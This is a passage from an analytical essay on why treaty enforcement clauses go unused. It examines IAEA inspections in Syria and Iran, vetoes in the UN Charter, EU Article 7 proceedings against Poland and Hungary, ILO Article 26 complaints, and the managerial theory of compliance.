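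The agency did make other intrusive visits, including 142 in 2010 known as complementary access. Inspectors can make these visits under the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives them wider rights to information and places. The Board treats the protocol as voluntary, and Syria had not accepted it. The 142 visits suggest that governments will tolerate access to unexpected places when it is routine and they have agreed to it in advance. However, the states that sign the protocol are probably the ones with the least to hide, so the comparison makes the protocol look better than it is.

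### Did restraint protect the agency in Syria?

The Board eventually acted without a special inspection. In June 2011 it found that Syria had violated its agreement by secretly building a reactor, and it reported the case to the Security Council, according to La Nación's 2026 article *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*. The Council took no action, and Syria continued to obstruct the investigation.

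Restraint avoided some harm. Syria stayed in the NPT and the agency, and the Board never had to vote on a request that it might have rejected. But Syria still refused the agency's voluntary requests for years, and the other members saw it. In September 2010 the agency reported that the delay was endangering evidence. Requesting a special inspection in 2009 would probably have led to another refusal and to the same referral two years earlier, with a stronger legal basis. It would probably not have opened the sites quickly. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), the agency took samples at three places linked to the reactor in 2024, 13 years after the referral.

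Access improved further after Assad fell in December 2024. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access after a meeting in June 2025, the Arms Control Association reported. Inspectors confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported that inspectors had also confirmed a plant that made the reactor's fuel and a store that held it. The Board closed the case by consensus on September 9, 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026).

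Governments drew different lessons from this. The UK government's *UK statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) credited dialogue and cooperation. A joint Nordic and Baltic statement, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *IAEA Board of Governors*, emphasized the opportunity created by the fall of the Assad regime. The timing favors the second reading, because years of dialogue with the old government had led to some sampling but had not settled the case. By being patient, the agency kept the case open until a government willing to cooperate took over, but it could not have known that one would.

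### Iran: refusal without a special inspection

On the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The dispute began with uranium traces at undeclared places in Iran. Inspectors entered three such places in 2019 and 2020 without a special inspection, but Iran did not credibly explain what they found. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

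The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), does not mention special inspections, but it declares it "essential and urgent" for Iran to provide access to the locations and material the agency requires. That phrase lets the Board override a dispute over a special inspection. The Board thus made much the same binding demand without using the term "special inspection," which had caused so much trouble, and it postponed the report to the Security Council. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in.

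Iran has cooperated only partly since then. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes a new law that allows Iran's Supreme National Security Council to withhold inspections until certain security conditions are met. In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo to report on the bombed sites, but set no date. It suspended most cooperation later that month, when UN sanctions returned, and canceled the Cairo arrangement after another Board resolution in November.

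In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolutions (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) listed five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board had held back its report. In their view, waiting had not improved cooperation. They argued that reporting Iran was now necessary to defend the agency's authority, whereas in Syria the fear of losing face had been a reason for restraint.

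The Board agreed to the referral by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, have vetoes. The concern is a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the agency last verified before the bombing. Director General Rafael Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

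Iran blames the attacks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November he said that holding Iran responsible would blame the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The four Western governments replied that the agency sees no technical obstacle to its inspectors returning. The agency's November 13 report asked only for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Its only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy.

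No prominent call for a special inspection in Iran has emerged in 2025 or 2026, and the agency would gain little from such an inspection. Most of the missing uranium was at declared facilities, where inspectors already have a right to go. Iran has not disclosed the exact location of its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, so the agency could not name the place it wanted to see. Paragraph 73 helps when inspectors have no legal right to enter a known place, but the obstacle in Iran is a lack of cooperation.

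Iran's behavior gives some support to the fear that pressure will backfire. It quadrupled its monthly output of 60 percent uranium after a Board resolution in November 2024, and it answered the next two critical resolutions with the new enrichment site and the end of the Cairo arrangement. But the Board's patience did not restore access either, and the bombing makes it hard to tell what effect either policy had. Nearly three months after the referral, Iran was still in the NPT, and President Masoud Pezeshkian had offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

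## Third view: the clauses were written to be hard to use (the UN Charter and EU Article 7)

Iran's case has now reached the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto sanctions. On the third view, negotiators put obstacles like this into treaties on purpose. They know that their own government or an ally may one day be accused, so they accept a severe penalty only if they can block it. The resulting clause looks strong, but one or a few members can prevent its use.

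If governments mainly feared the burden of accusing or the damage to the institution, as the first two views hold, few would make accusations. If the voting rule is the obstacle, we would expect governments to make accusations and lose the vote, or to stop before a vote because they expect to lose. Both have happened at the UN and in the European Union.

### Why negotiators leave punishment out

Many treaties have no penalties. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012), studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found punishment clauses in 77 of them (33 percent), counting treaties that let members complain to the Security Council. The share ranged from 46 percent of economic agreements to 9 percent of environmental ones.

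Koremenos then built a statistical model to predict which agreements would have a punishment clause. Its predictors included whether members had a strong incentive to cheat and whether a change in domestic politics might tempt a government to break its word. The model classified about 85 percent of the agreements correctly. Fourteen agreements had no punishment clause even though the model estimated at least a 50 percent chance that they would, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and a treaty on collective security.

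She suspected that in some of these cases the members understood that they might punish a violator but chose not to say so in the text. Her leading example was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives members large incentives to cheat and contains no penalties. Another example was the 1999 convention against financing terrorism, which does not mention the Security Council, though the Council adopted a resolution that in effect enforces it.

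Silence leaves governments free to go easy on their friends, so it should appeal most to groups of countries that differ politically. Koremenos found some support for this. Among the nine of the 14 unusual agreements that had scores on a seven-point democracy scale, the two most dissimilar members were 4.4 points apart on average, compared with 1.6 points in the other scored agreements. But another democracy index showed no such pattern, and the gap in how members voted at the UN was too small to be statistically significant. Several of the 14 are human rights treaties, which may be silent because domestic courts and campaigners do the enforcing. The evidence that the silence was deliberate is therefore suggestive at best.

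In *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, Hovi and Skodvin (2017) argued that a treaty includes enforcement only if members have a reason to cheat and the major states accept it. Negotiators usually work by consensus, which gives at least each major state a veto over the text. Hovi and Skodvin expected the United States to support enforcement that would change other countries' behavior a lot and its own very little, and to oppose enforcement that would do the reverse. They developed the argument with examples from five treaties and 14 interviews, so it is better read as an illustrated hypothesis than as a test.

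A veto over the use of a clause fits this logic. A state with a veto can support a strong penalty because the other members can never apply it to that state. The veto also gives the state much the same freedom as silence does, since it can decide case by case whether a friend deserves to be punished.

Weaker states want protection too. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found that founding treaties were more likely to include vetoes or exit clauses when the founders were more unequal in power. They also found that one safeguard tends to replace the other. Exit clauses appeared in 41 percent of organizations that decide unanimously but in 77 percent of those that give some members more votes than others. They concluded that founders offered these safeguards to persuade reluctant states to join.

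### Expulsion and suspension at the UN

The UN Charter contains the best-documented bargain of this kind. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the great powers insisted on privileged status in the new organization. Tom Connally, a US senator and delegate, tore up a draft of the Charter in front of the smaller states to show them that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter.

Under Article 6 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, and any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the recommendation. The Charter does not require an accused state to abstain, so a permanent member can veto its own expulsion. Under Article 5, a state can be suspended only if the Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against it and then recommends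 the suspension. A permanent member can veto either step against itself.

The clearest test came in 1974, over South Africa. African states had campaigned for years against apartheid and South Africa's rule over Namibia, which the World Court had declared illegal in 1971. On October 30, 1974, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution from Cameroon, Iraq, Kenya and Mauritania that recommended expelling South Africa from the UN. Ten members voted for it, one more than the required nine, and Austria and Costa Rica abstained. The United States, Britain and France vetoed it, the first time three permanent members had vetoed the same resolution.

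The three governments said they opposed apartheid but thought expulsion would remove South Africa from the UN's influence and set a bad precedent. The argument has some merit, but all three also had substantial trade and investment in South Africa, and France was one of its main arms suppliers. Both their public reasons and their interests favored voting against expulsion, so the vote cannot show which mattered more.

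The Assembly got around the veto within two weeks. Its president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that because the Assembly had rejected the South African delegation's credentials, the delegation could not take part in the session. Members upheld the ruling on November 12 by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) calls this an expulsion, but South Africa remained a UN member and lost only its place in the Assembly. It returned to the Assembly in 1994, after apartheid ended.

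South Africa's case supports the third view better than any other at the UN, because there were plenty of accusers and only the veto stopped them. It also shows the limits of drafting, because a determined majority used a routine check of delegates' papers to impose much of what a suspension would have done.

### Enforcing the World Court's judgments

The Council also has the power, which it has never used, to enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice. Under Article 94(2) of the Charter, if one side in a case ignores a judgment, the other may turn to the Council. The Council may then recommend or order measures "if it deems necessary", so it has no duty to act.

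Only Nicaragua has invoked the article. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbors. That October the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for "full and immediate compliance". The General Assembly adopted nearly the same text within a week, but its resolution was not binding. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the country's claim for compensation in 1991.

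The lack of other attempts partly reflects how often states obey the Court. According to a 2004 study by the lawyer Constanze Schulte, which Garay and colleagues cite, governments had openly defied its judgments in only four cases. Another study from that year found full compliance with 80 percent of judgments from 1946 to 1987 and 60 percent from 1987 to 2004. Compliance is weaker with provisional measures, the binding orders the Court issues while a case is in progress. One 2023 estimate put it at around 50 percent and falling.

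Some of the most prominent recent cases of defiance involve states protected by a veto. In 2022 the Court ordered Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia refused. In 2024 the Court issued three sets of orders to Israel, a close ally of the United States, over the war in Gaza. Garay and colleagues judge that Israel has not complied. It is unclear whether Article 94(2) covers such orders, because the article mentions only judgments.

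The three authors propose enforcing the Court's decisions without the Council. They argue that a state that defies the Court wrongs every other state, because it weakens the main peaceful alternative to war. If so, any state could respond with countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that international law permits in response to another state's violation. These might include freezing assets or suspending landing rights, but never force, and the combined response would have to be proportionate to the harm.

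To coordinate all this, the General Assembly could create what the authors call an Outcasting Council. It would monitor compliance, choose measures against a state that defied the Court and lift them once the state complied. The Assembly could also refuse to elect that state's nominees as judges. It has already voted out one Russian judge, in November 2023, which left the Court without a Russian or Soviet judge for the first time.

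One objection to countermeasures is that the Charter leaves enforcement of the International Court of Justice's judgments to the Security Council. The US Supreme Court took that position in 2008, when it called Article 94(2) the sole remedy for noncompliance. Garay and colleagues reply that the article lets the Council act but does not forbid others to do so. Another objection is that powerful states would use countermeasures far more than weak ones. They accept this risk, but they expect weaker states to act jointly and think uneven enforcement is better than none.

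Their plan would remove the veto, but it would still need states willing to act. Countermeasures against the United States or Russia would hurt the countries that imposed them, which brings back the problem of the accuser's burden. The plan would also require members of the Outcasting Council to accept measures against themselves, so the states most likely to defy the Court would have good reason not to join, although the Council could still target them.

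### How Article 7 of the EU Treaty works

The European Union has no permanent members, and the accused cannot vote in its own case. Its strongest clause still gives every other government a veto at the decisive point. EU members added Article 7 in 1997, as they prepared to admit countries that had recently been communist. It protects the values on which the Union rests, including democracy and the rule of law, and it has three stages:

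| Stage | Who can propose it | Vote needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A third of members, the Commission or the European Parliament | Four fifths of the Council, without the accused | A finding that there is a clear risk of a serious breach |
| Finding of breach | A third of members or the Commission | All national leaders except the accused's | A finding that there is a serious and persistent breach |
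| Suspension | No separate proposal | A qualified majority of the Council, which takes account of population | The accused loses some rights, which may include its vote, but keeps its obligations |

The Parliament must also consent to the warning and to the finding of breach. With 27 member states, the warning needs the votes of 21 of the other 26 governments. The finding of breach needs all 26, though an abstention does not block it. Suspending the state's rights after that is comparatively easy, so the unanimous vote is the main obstacle.

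Unanimity is much harder to reach than a four-fifths majority. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 26 governments has a 5 percent chance of voting no, independently of the others. A four-fifths majority is then almost certain, but unanimity occurs only about 26 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 26). If one government keeps a promise to vote no, unanimity is impossible, but a four-fifths majority still has a 99 percent chance.

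This creates a loophole when two governments are accused at the same time. Each loses its vote in its own case but keeps it in the other's, so each can protect the other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said in early 2016 that his country would never support sanctions against Poland. Some legal scholars proposed handling the two cases together and barring both governments from voting. But the EU treaties exclude only "the Member State in question" from the vote, and the Council never tried the proposal.

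### Poland and Hungary

The Commission began the case against Poland in December 2017, after the governing Law and Justice party had brought the courts under closer political control. The Parliament began the case against Hungary in September 2018, citing concerns about judicial independence, corruption, media freedom and the rights of minorities and migrants. Neither case has reached the sanctions stage (Genovese 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*).

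Poland's case ended without a vote on the warning. A coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced the Law and Justice government in December 2023 and promised to restore the independence of the courts. The Commission closed the case in 2024. It also released €137 billion in EU money that it had held back under other rules, which make particular grants and loans conditional on the rule of law.

Hungary thereby lost its protector, but in January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not let the EU punish Hungary for defending its sovereignty. The Council kept holding hearings, where Hungary presented its position and other governments asked questions. The eighth took place on May 27, 2025, more than six years after the case began (European Movement Ireland, *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU*, 2025). Around that time a diplomat told Euronews (2025) that the governments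 probably did not have "the required votes" to go further.

After the ninth hearing, on October 21, 2025, Denmark's minister for European affairs complained that Hungary was still rejecting the other members' concerns, as Agence Europe's *Hungary continues to reject concerns* reported. Even so, the procedure may have had some effect on Hungary's government. bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* cited a report by the investigative site VSquare, based on unnamed sources close to the government, that Orbán had come to see the procedure as a real threat, partly because the opposition might exploit it in the 2026 election.

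Orbán lost that election in April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Before the Council held another hearing in June, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, published a review of what Hungary still needed to change. The European Parliament then began considering whether to withdraw the case it had started.

Withdrawal also needs a two-thirds majority, which is 480 of the Parliament's 719 members if all vote. Genovese counted 184 members in the center-right European People's Party (EPP), which includes Magyar's party, and almost 200 in three conservative and far-right groups that had always opposed the procedure. Without the Socialists and the liberals, supporters of withdrawal would be about 100 votes short.

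The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026) argues that Hungary no longer breaches EU values. Tineke Strik, the Dutch member leading the Parliament's review, told Genovese that one of her criteria was the repeal of a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition. As of September, the Hungarian government had neither repealed the law nor said it would.

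On December 7, Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Socialists were demanding further reforms. The issue had also become part of bargaining over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle of posts. Party interests therefore affect both whether the procedure goes forward and when it ends.

### The budget rule, which needed fewer votes

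In December 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council approves them by qualified majority (15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the population), so no single ally of that member can block them.

The Council first used the rule against Hungary on December 15, 2022, nearly two years after the regulation's adoption. It suspended about €6.3 billion, or 55 percent of the commitments in three programs for poorer regions. It also barred new EU funding for universities that Hungary had placed under public interest trusts, which affected student exchanges and research grants.

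The Commission had identified problems in public procurement, conflicts of interest, the work of prosecutors and the wider anti-corruption system. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reported that the Council lifted the measures in October 2026. Magyar's government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation. Only €4.2 billion was left to release, largely because suspended commitments lapse after a few years. Hungary had permanently lost most of the other €2.1 billion.

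This comparison is some of the best evidence for the third view. The same governments faced the same accused over the same years, and they acted under the rule with the lower threshold. But other differences may also have mattered. Withholding money is milder than taking away a country's vote, and the regulation covers only breaches that affect the EU's finances. Governments that pay more into the budget than they receive also had a direct interest in protecting it.

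Accused governments still had some influence over the regulation and its use. The Commission's 2018 proposal would have put measures into effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted to stop them, but the final text requires a qualified majority in favor. In late 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's long-term budget, which needs unanimity, and lifted their veto only after other leaders agreed that the Commission would wait for a ruling from the EU's top court before using the regulation. In December 2022 the Council suspended less than the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed, in a deal in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. A government can trade its vetoes on other matters for a lighter penalty.

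### Could members have changed the rules?

Critics of the third view can argue that if most members had wanted to expel South Africa or suspend Hungary, they could have amended the clause. Blaming its wording may therefore only excuse a lack of will.

The objection underestimates how easily the states these clauses protect can block changes to them. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members. An amendment to the EU treaties needs ratification by every member, so Hungary would have had to agree to make its own suspension easier. Members have amended both texts, but not in ways that threatened any state that held a veto. In the 1960s the UN enlarged the Security Council from 11 to 15 seats without changing the permanent members' veto. The EU added the warning stage to Article 7 in 2001, when no member was facing the procedure,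 and still required unanimity to find a breach.

The objection is stronger if it is about ways around a clause rather than amendments to it. The General Assembly excluded South Africa's delegation without a new Charter, and the EU cut Hungary's funds without a new treaty. In both cases a majority that wanted to act found a procedure without a veto. Where members did not look for such a procedure, the fault may lie more with them than with the text.

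The third view has the most trouble explaining why the Council has not voted at the warning stage of Article 7. Blocking a warning would have taken six governments, so one ally could not have done it. Yet the Council did not vote on a warning against Poland, and it has not voted on one against Hungary in more than eight years. Governments may have seen little point in a quarrel over a warning when a single government could veto the next stage. If so, the unanimity rule discouraged the easier vote as well. Many may also have been reluctant to condemn a government whose agreement they needed on sanctions, taxes and the budget. Without a vote, there is no public record of which governments would have supported a warning.

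## Fourth view: a clause can work without being used (ILO complaints)

The EU Council never voted on Hungary's case, but unnamed sources close to Orbán's government reportedly said that the procedure worried him. On the fourth view, governments that fear a clause may avoid the conduct that would trigger it, or make concessions once accused, so that only the most stubborn face the full procedure. If this shadow effect is strong, rare use may be a sign that the clause works.

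### Why counting uses is misleading

Suppose ten governments want to break a treaty. If the threat of punishment works, it deters nine, and the organization punishes the tenth. If the threat doesn't work, all ten break the treaty, and the organization punishes only one.

| | The threat works | The clause is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be violators | 10 | 10 |
| Deterred | 9 | 0 |
| Visible violations | 1 | 10 |
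| Uses of the clause | 1 | 1 |
| Uses per visible violation | 1 in 1 | 1 in 10 |

The clause is used once in both cases, so they can be told apart only by the number of uses per visible violation. But if eight of the ten violations under the dead clause stay secret, its ratio rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2.

Settlements cause a bigger problem. Suppose all ten governments break the treaty, somebody accuses each of them, nine settle and one goes through the full procedure. The ratio is 1 in 10, the same as for the dead clause, but the threat has ended nine violations if the nine governments keep their promises and none if they don't. The only way to find out is to check what they did after they settled.

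The ILO's Article 26 complaint is the best case for this, because the complaints and the settlements are both public.

### Who can file a complaint

Under Article 26 of the ILO Constitution, any Conference delegate, the Governing Body, or another member that has ratified the same convention can start the complaint procedure. The first British draft, in 1919, did not give delegates this right. The Belgian politician Vandervelde proposed adding it, according to Ushakova's study of the procedure, *El procedimiento de queja en el sistema de supervisión y control* (2026).

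Delegates have since become the main accusers. Governments filed only two of the complaints that led to commissions of inquiry: Ghana's against Portugal in 1961 and Portugal's against Liberia in 1962. Both arose from political quarrels between states. The Governing Body itself began a case against Chile's military junta, and delegates, usually workers' delegates, began nearly all the others. Employer delegates accused Nicaragua in 1987 and Venezuela in 2015, and several filed the complaint against Nicaragua that led to the newest commission (ILO 2025).

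The right to file matters because it lets accusations come from people who have no embassy, alliance or arms contract to protect. They can also file from abroad, as unionists from Italy, Japan, South Africa, Pakistan and Brazil did against Bangladesh in 2019, according to The Financial Express' *Govt urges withdrawal of complaint over non-compliance with ILO conventions* (2025). A local unionist may risk far more than a diplomat. Belarus imprisoned Aliaksandr Yarashuk, a union leader who sat on the Governing Body, and in 2026 the ILO was still urging the government to return his passport and resume his pension.

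Accusers can also share the loss they risk by complaining. The complaint against Venezuela had 33 signatories. In the worked example for the first view, a lone accuser lost 0.5 units. If 33 accusers split that loss equally, each would lose about 0.015 units.

Easy access also invites complaints that aren't meant to enforce a convention. In June 2022 the head of Belarus's trade union federation accused all 27 EU countries of violating conventions on discrimination and employment policy, because they had imposed sanctions on Belarus. The complaint was inadmissible because he had not filed it during the Conference session and did not allege that any of the 27 had failed to apply the conventions at home.

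The shadow effect depends on governments believing that somebody will accuse them. ILO members can expect that, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone almost 30 years without a challenge inspection, so its inspection clause probably has a much weaker shadow effect, however easy it is to trigger.

### What a government gains by settling

The Governing Body decides whether a complaint leads to a commission. It may first ask the government for a reply, and it "may" appoint a commission if the reply does not satisfy it. The Constitution sets no deadline. According to *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions*, a guide by the human rights federation FIDH, a commission needs strong support from governments, employers and workers.

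Governments try to avoid commissions mainly because of the publicity. Every member must give a commission any relevant information it has, and the ILO must publish the report. The accused government then has three months to say whether it accepts the recommendations and, if not, whether it will take the case to the International Court of Justice. The original rules, in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, also let a commission name economic measures that other governments would be justified in taking. A later reform deleted this, leaving the open-ended Article 33 as the only measure beyond publicity.

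A moderate threat of a commission can lead a government to change its law without changing its practice much, as a simple calculation with invented numbers suggests. Suppose that a commission would harm a government by 10 units and that there is a 40 percent chance that the Governing Body will appoint one. The government should then be willing to accept up to 4 units of harm to end the complaint. If passing a new law would harm it by 1 unit, and both passing and enforcing the law would harm it by 6, it will offer only to pass the law. If the Governing Body insisted on enforcement, the government would rather risk a commission, unless the chance of one rose above 60 percent.

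The chance of a commission is higher than the one in four that the employers' federation's figures imply. According to Ushakova, the ILO registered the Belarusian complaint 27 times, once for each EU country. Removing those entries reduces the minimum number of complaints from 62 to 35, about the number FIDH gives, and raises the rate to as much as three commissions for every seven complaints. Ushakova writes that the great majority of complaints ended before a commission, which is true of the full list, but the majority is much smaller without the 27 duplicates.

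### Complaints that ended in a negotiated program

The first complaint, in 1934, ended this way. An Indian workers' delegate complained about working hours on the railways, and the case closed at the first stage when the government promised to act.

Qatar is the best modern example of the fourth view. In June 2014 delegates accused it of violating conventions on forced labour and labour inspection. Much of the complaint concerned kafala, a sponsorship system that ties migrant workers to their employer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO decision on complaint concerning Qatar's non-observance*, the Governing Body gave Qatar a year to reform in March 2016 before it decided whether to appoint a commission of inquiry, and in March 2017 it postponed the decision until November.

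Qatar acted as the date approached. On August 16, 2017 it created committees to settle workers' disputes, and on August 22 it adopted a law on domestic workers. By late October it had signed 36 worker protection agreements with countries that supply much of its labour (Nebehay 2017, *ILO closes workers' complaint against World Cup host Qatar*). On November 8 the Governing Body unanimously closed the complaint after a 45-minute meeting.

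In return, Qatar accepted a three-year program with the ILO, from 2018 to 2020. Under the program, described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO Governing Body welcomes Qatar’s commitment to bolster migrant worker rights*, Qatar would replace kafala with an ordinary employment contract. The program also covered employers confiscating passports or replacing contracts that workers had signed, and the limits on changing jobs and leaving the country.

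The timing suggests that the threat of a commission mattered, since two laws and the labour agreements came within three months of the decision. But Qatar was also preparing to host the 2022 World Cup under intense press scrutiny, and we can't tell from the dates how much each pressure contributed. The Governing Body closed the case before the program had begun, so it was judging new laws and a plan. Qatar carried out some of the plan. It ended exit permits for most workers, and in 2020 it dropped the rule that workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Human rights groups continued to report unpaid wages and employers who obstructed job changes.

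Guatemala is the weaker example. At the 2012 Conference, several workers' delegates accused it of violating the convention on freedom of association. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, they cited observations that ILO experts had been making since 1989, including on murders of union leaders and death threats against them. The government agreed on a roadmap in 2013, and the Governing Body closed the complaint on November 8, 2018.

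The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) doubted the agreement from the start. Its *2013 Annual Survey of Violations of Trade Union Rights* (2013) noted that earlier governments had signed similar agreements and that this one might bring only more broken promises. In March 2013, gunmen had killed a health workers' leader days after an ILO mission left Guatemala. By January 2014 the ITUC had counted 63 unionists killed since 2007, according to its statement published by Scoop as *Guatemala*.

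There is little evidence that practice in Guatemala really changed after the closure in 2018. According to the ITUC, the leader of a teachers' union was murdered sixteen days later, and the labour ministry approved only 14 collective agreements that year. By June 2022 Guatemala was again answering to a Conference committee about the same convention. Unions told the committee that freedom of association in the garment industry was "virtually impossible", according to IndustriALL's *Guatemala must respect freedom of association* (2022). In October 2023 a leader of the banana workers' union was murdered on her way home from work, as the ITUC reported in *Guatemala is one of the 10 worst countries in the world*.

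PBI-Canada's *International Labour Organization to report on Guatemala’s compliance with ILO conventions* (2026) reports three more killings of unionists in 2024, citing the ITUC's yearly index. The earlier count of 63 averages about nine a year, so the killings may have become less frequent. But the two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases, and some victims may have died for reasons unrelated to their union work.

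### Complaints pending in 2025 and 2026

Guatemala's case came before the Governing Body again in 2025. This time the complaint also covered a second convention, on collective bargaining, which suggests it was a new complaint, but Guatemalan accounts describe a single case running since 2012. Prensa Libre's *OIT pone fin a queja laboral contra Guatemala después de 14 años* (2026) reported on November 19, 2026 that the ILO had ended the case. The table compares this case with others.

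| Accused | Filed | What the government offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | June 2014 | New laws, 36 labour agreements and a three-year program | Closed November 2017 |
| Guatemala | 2012 | Roadmap agreed in 2013 | Closed November 2018; later case closed November 2026 |
| Bangladesh | June 2019 | Roadmap for 2021–2026 | Decision put off until at least March 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | By November 2025 | Agreement with workers' representatives | Closed November 2026 |
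| Nicaragua | 2023 | Nothing that satisfied the Governing Body | Commission set up March 2025 |

Nicaragua fits the fourth view's prediction that only the most stubborn governments end up before a commission. It gave notice that it would leave the ILO in February 2025, the month before the Governing Body decided to appoint a commission. If commissions mostly deal with governments like Nicaragua's, their record will look poor even when the threat of a commission works well on other governments.

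Bangladesh is an example of how long a government can go without either settling a complaint or being sanctioned. In March 2026 the European Union, speaking also for ten other countries, listed real changes: Bangladesh had ratified three more conventions, an interim government had amended the main labour law by ordinance, and criminal cases against thousands of workers had been dropped. But the new parliament still had to endorse the ordinance, and reform of the separate law for export processing zones was unfinished. Nobody had investigated the killings and injuries of workers and activists during the 2023 wage protests.

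In December 2025, Bangladesh asked for the complaint to be withdrawn. At the March session, 47 countries voiced support for its newly elected government, according to a message to Dhaka cited in Dhaka Tribune's *47 countries voice full support for Bangladesh govt at ILO session* (2026). The Governing Body postponed its decision by another year, so the complaint will be almost eight years old when it next comes up.

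### Settlement as a way to make a complaint go away

Critics of the fourth view can point to this delay. A government facing a complaint only has to offer enough to keep a majority from voting for a commission, and it can make a new offer before each session. FIDH notes that some complaints come to nothing. The procedure can take from nine months to several years.

In 2018, ILO members discussed whether to write detailed rules for handling complaints. Some opposed the idea because the lack of rules lets the Governing Body look for alternatives to a commission, and they thought a commission did little to resolve a conflict. Others replied that the search for alternatives had gone on too long and had led to drawn-out debates, uncertainty and a lack of transparency. Ushakova sides with the second group but doubts that firm deadlines can coexist with a method based on persuasion and assistance.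 That difficulty may be why the members agreed only to start with a guide to existing practice.

The accusers' consent gives some protection against empty settlements. The Governing Body's vote on Qatar was unanimous, so its workers' members accepted the terms, and workers' representatives negotiated the agreement with Saudi Arabia. But the unionists who file and settle complaints are often not the people harmed. Migrant workers in the Gulf had little say in either settlement, and Amnesty objected on their behalf to the closure of the Saudi complaint.

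Guatemala's second closure followed much the same pattern as Qatar's. The government presented its progress on union rights at the November 2026 session (Barrios Mendez 2026, *Guatemala participa en la 358.ª reunión del Consejo de Administración*). President Bernardo Arévalo welcomed the closure as good news (Naya 2026, *Cierran queja contra Guatemala por vulneración de derechos laborales*). Before the end of the month, the labour ministry and the ILO had signed an EU-backed project on decent work (Molina Cetino 2026, *Mintrab y OIT firman alianza estratégica*). Such projects may well help workers, but they begin after the pressure of the complaint has ended.

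Under the ILO Constitution, a government that ignored a commission and now says it has complied can ask for a new commission to verify this, and a favorable finding ends any measures under Article 33. The Constitution requires no such check when a government settles earlier. The ILO's regular supervision continues, but if the government does not keep its promises, somebody has to file a new complaint.

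## Fifth view: penalties are the wrong remedy for most violations (WHO)

Guatemala and the ILO signed their decent work project only after the complaint had ended. On the fifth view, such help should come first, because most governments break treaties for reasons that punishment cannot fix. If so, leaving the strongest clauses unused may be sensible.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, offers the best case for this view. Its members have promised to detect disease outbreaks and report them quickly, but many lack the laboratories to do so. The WHO is also a hard test of the view, because a government with excellent laboratories can still choose to hide an outbreak.

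### The managerial argument

The standard statement of this argument is *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former undersecretary of the Air Force. They thought governments rarely violate treaties on purpose. Critics later called this position the managerial school because it treats violations as problems to manage rather than offenses to punish.

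In their view, apparent violations often have one of three causes. One is ambiguity. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes hide a disagreement behind words that each side can read in its own way. A 1972 missile defense treaty allowed certain radars only on each country's periphery, and lawyers could argue either way about whether some Soviet radars 400 kilometers from the border broke that rule.

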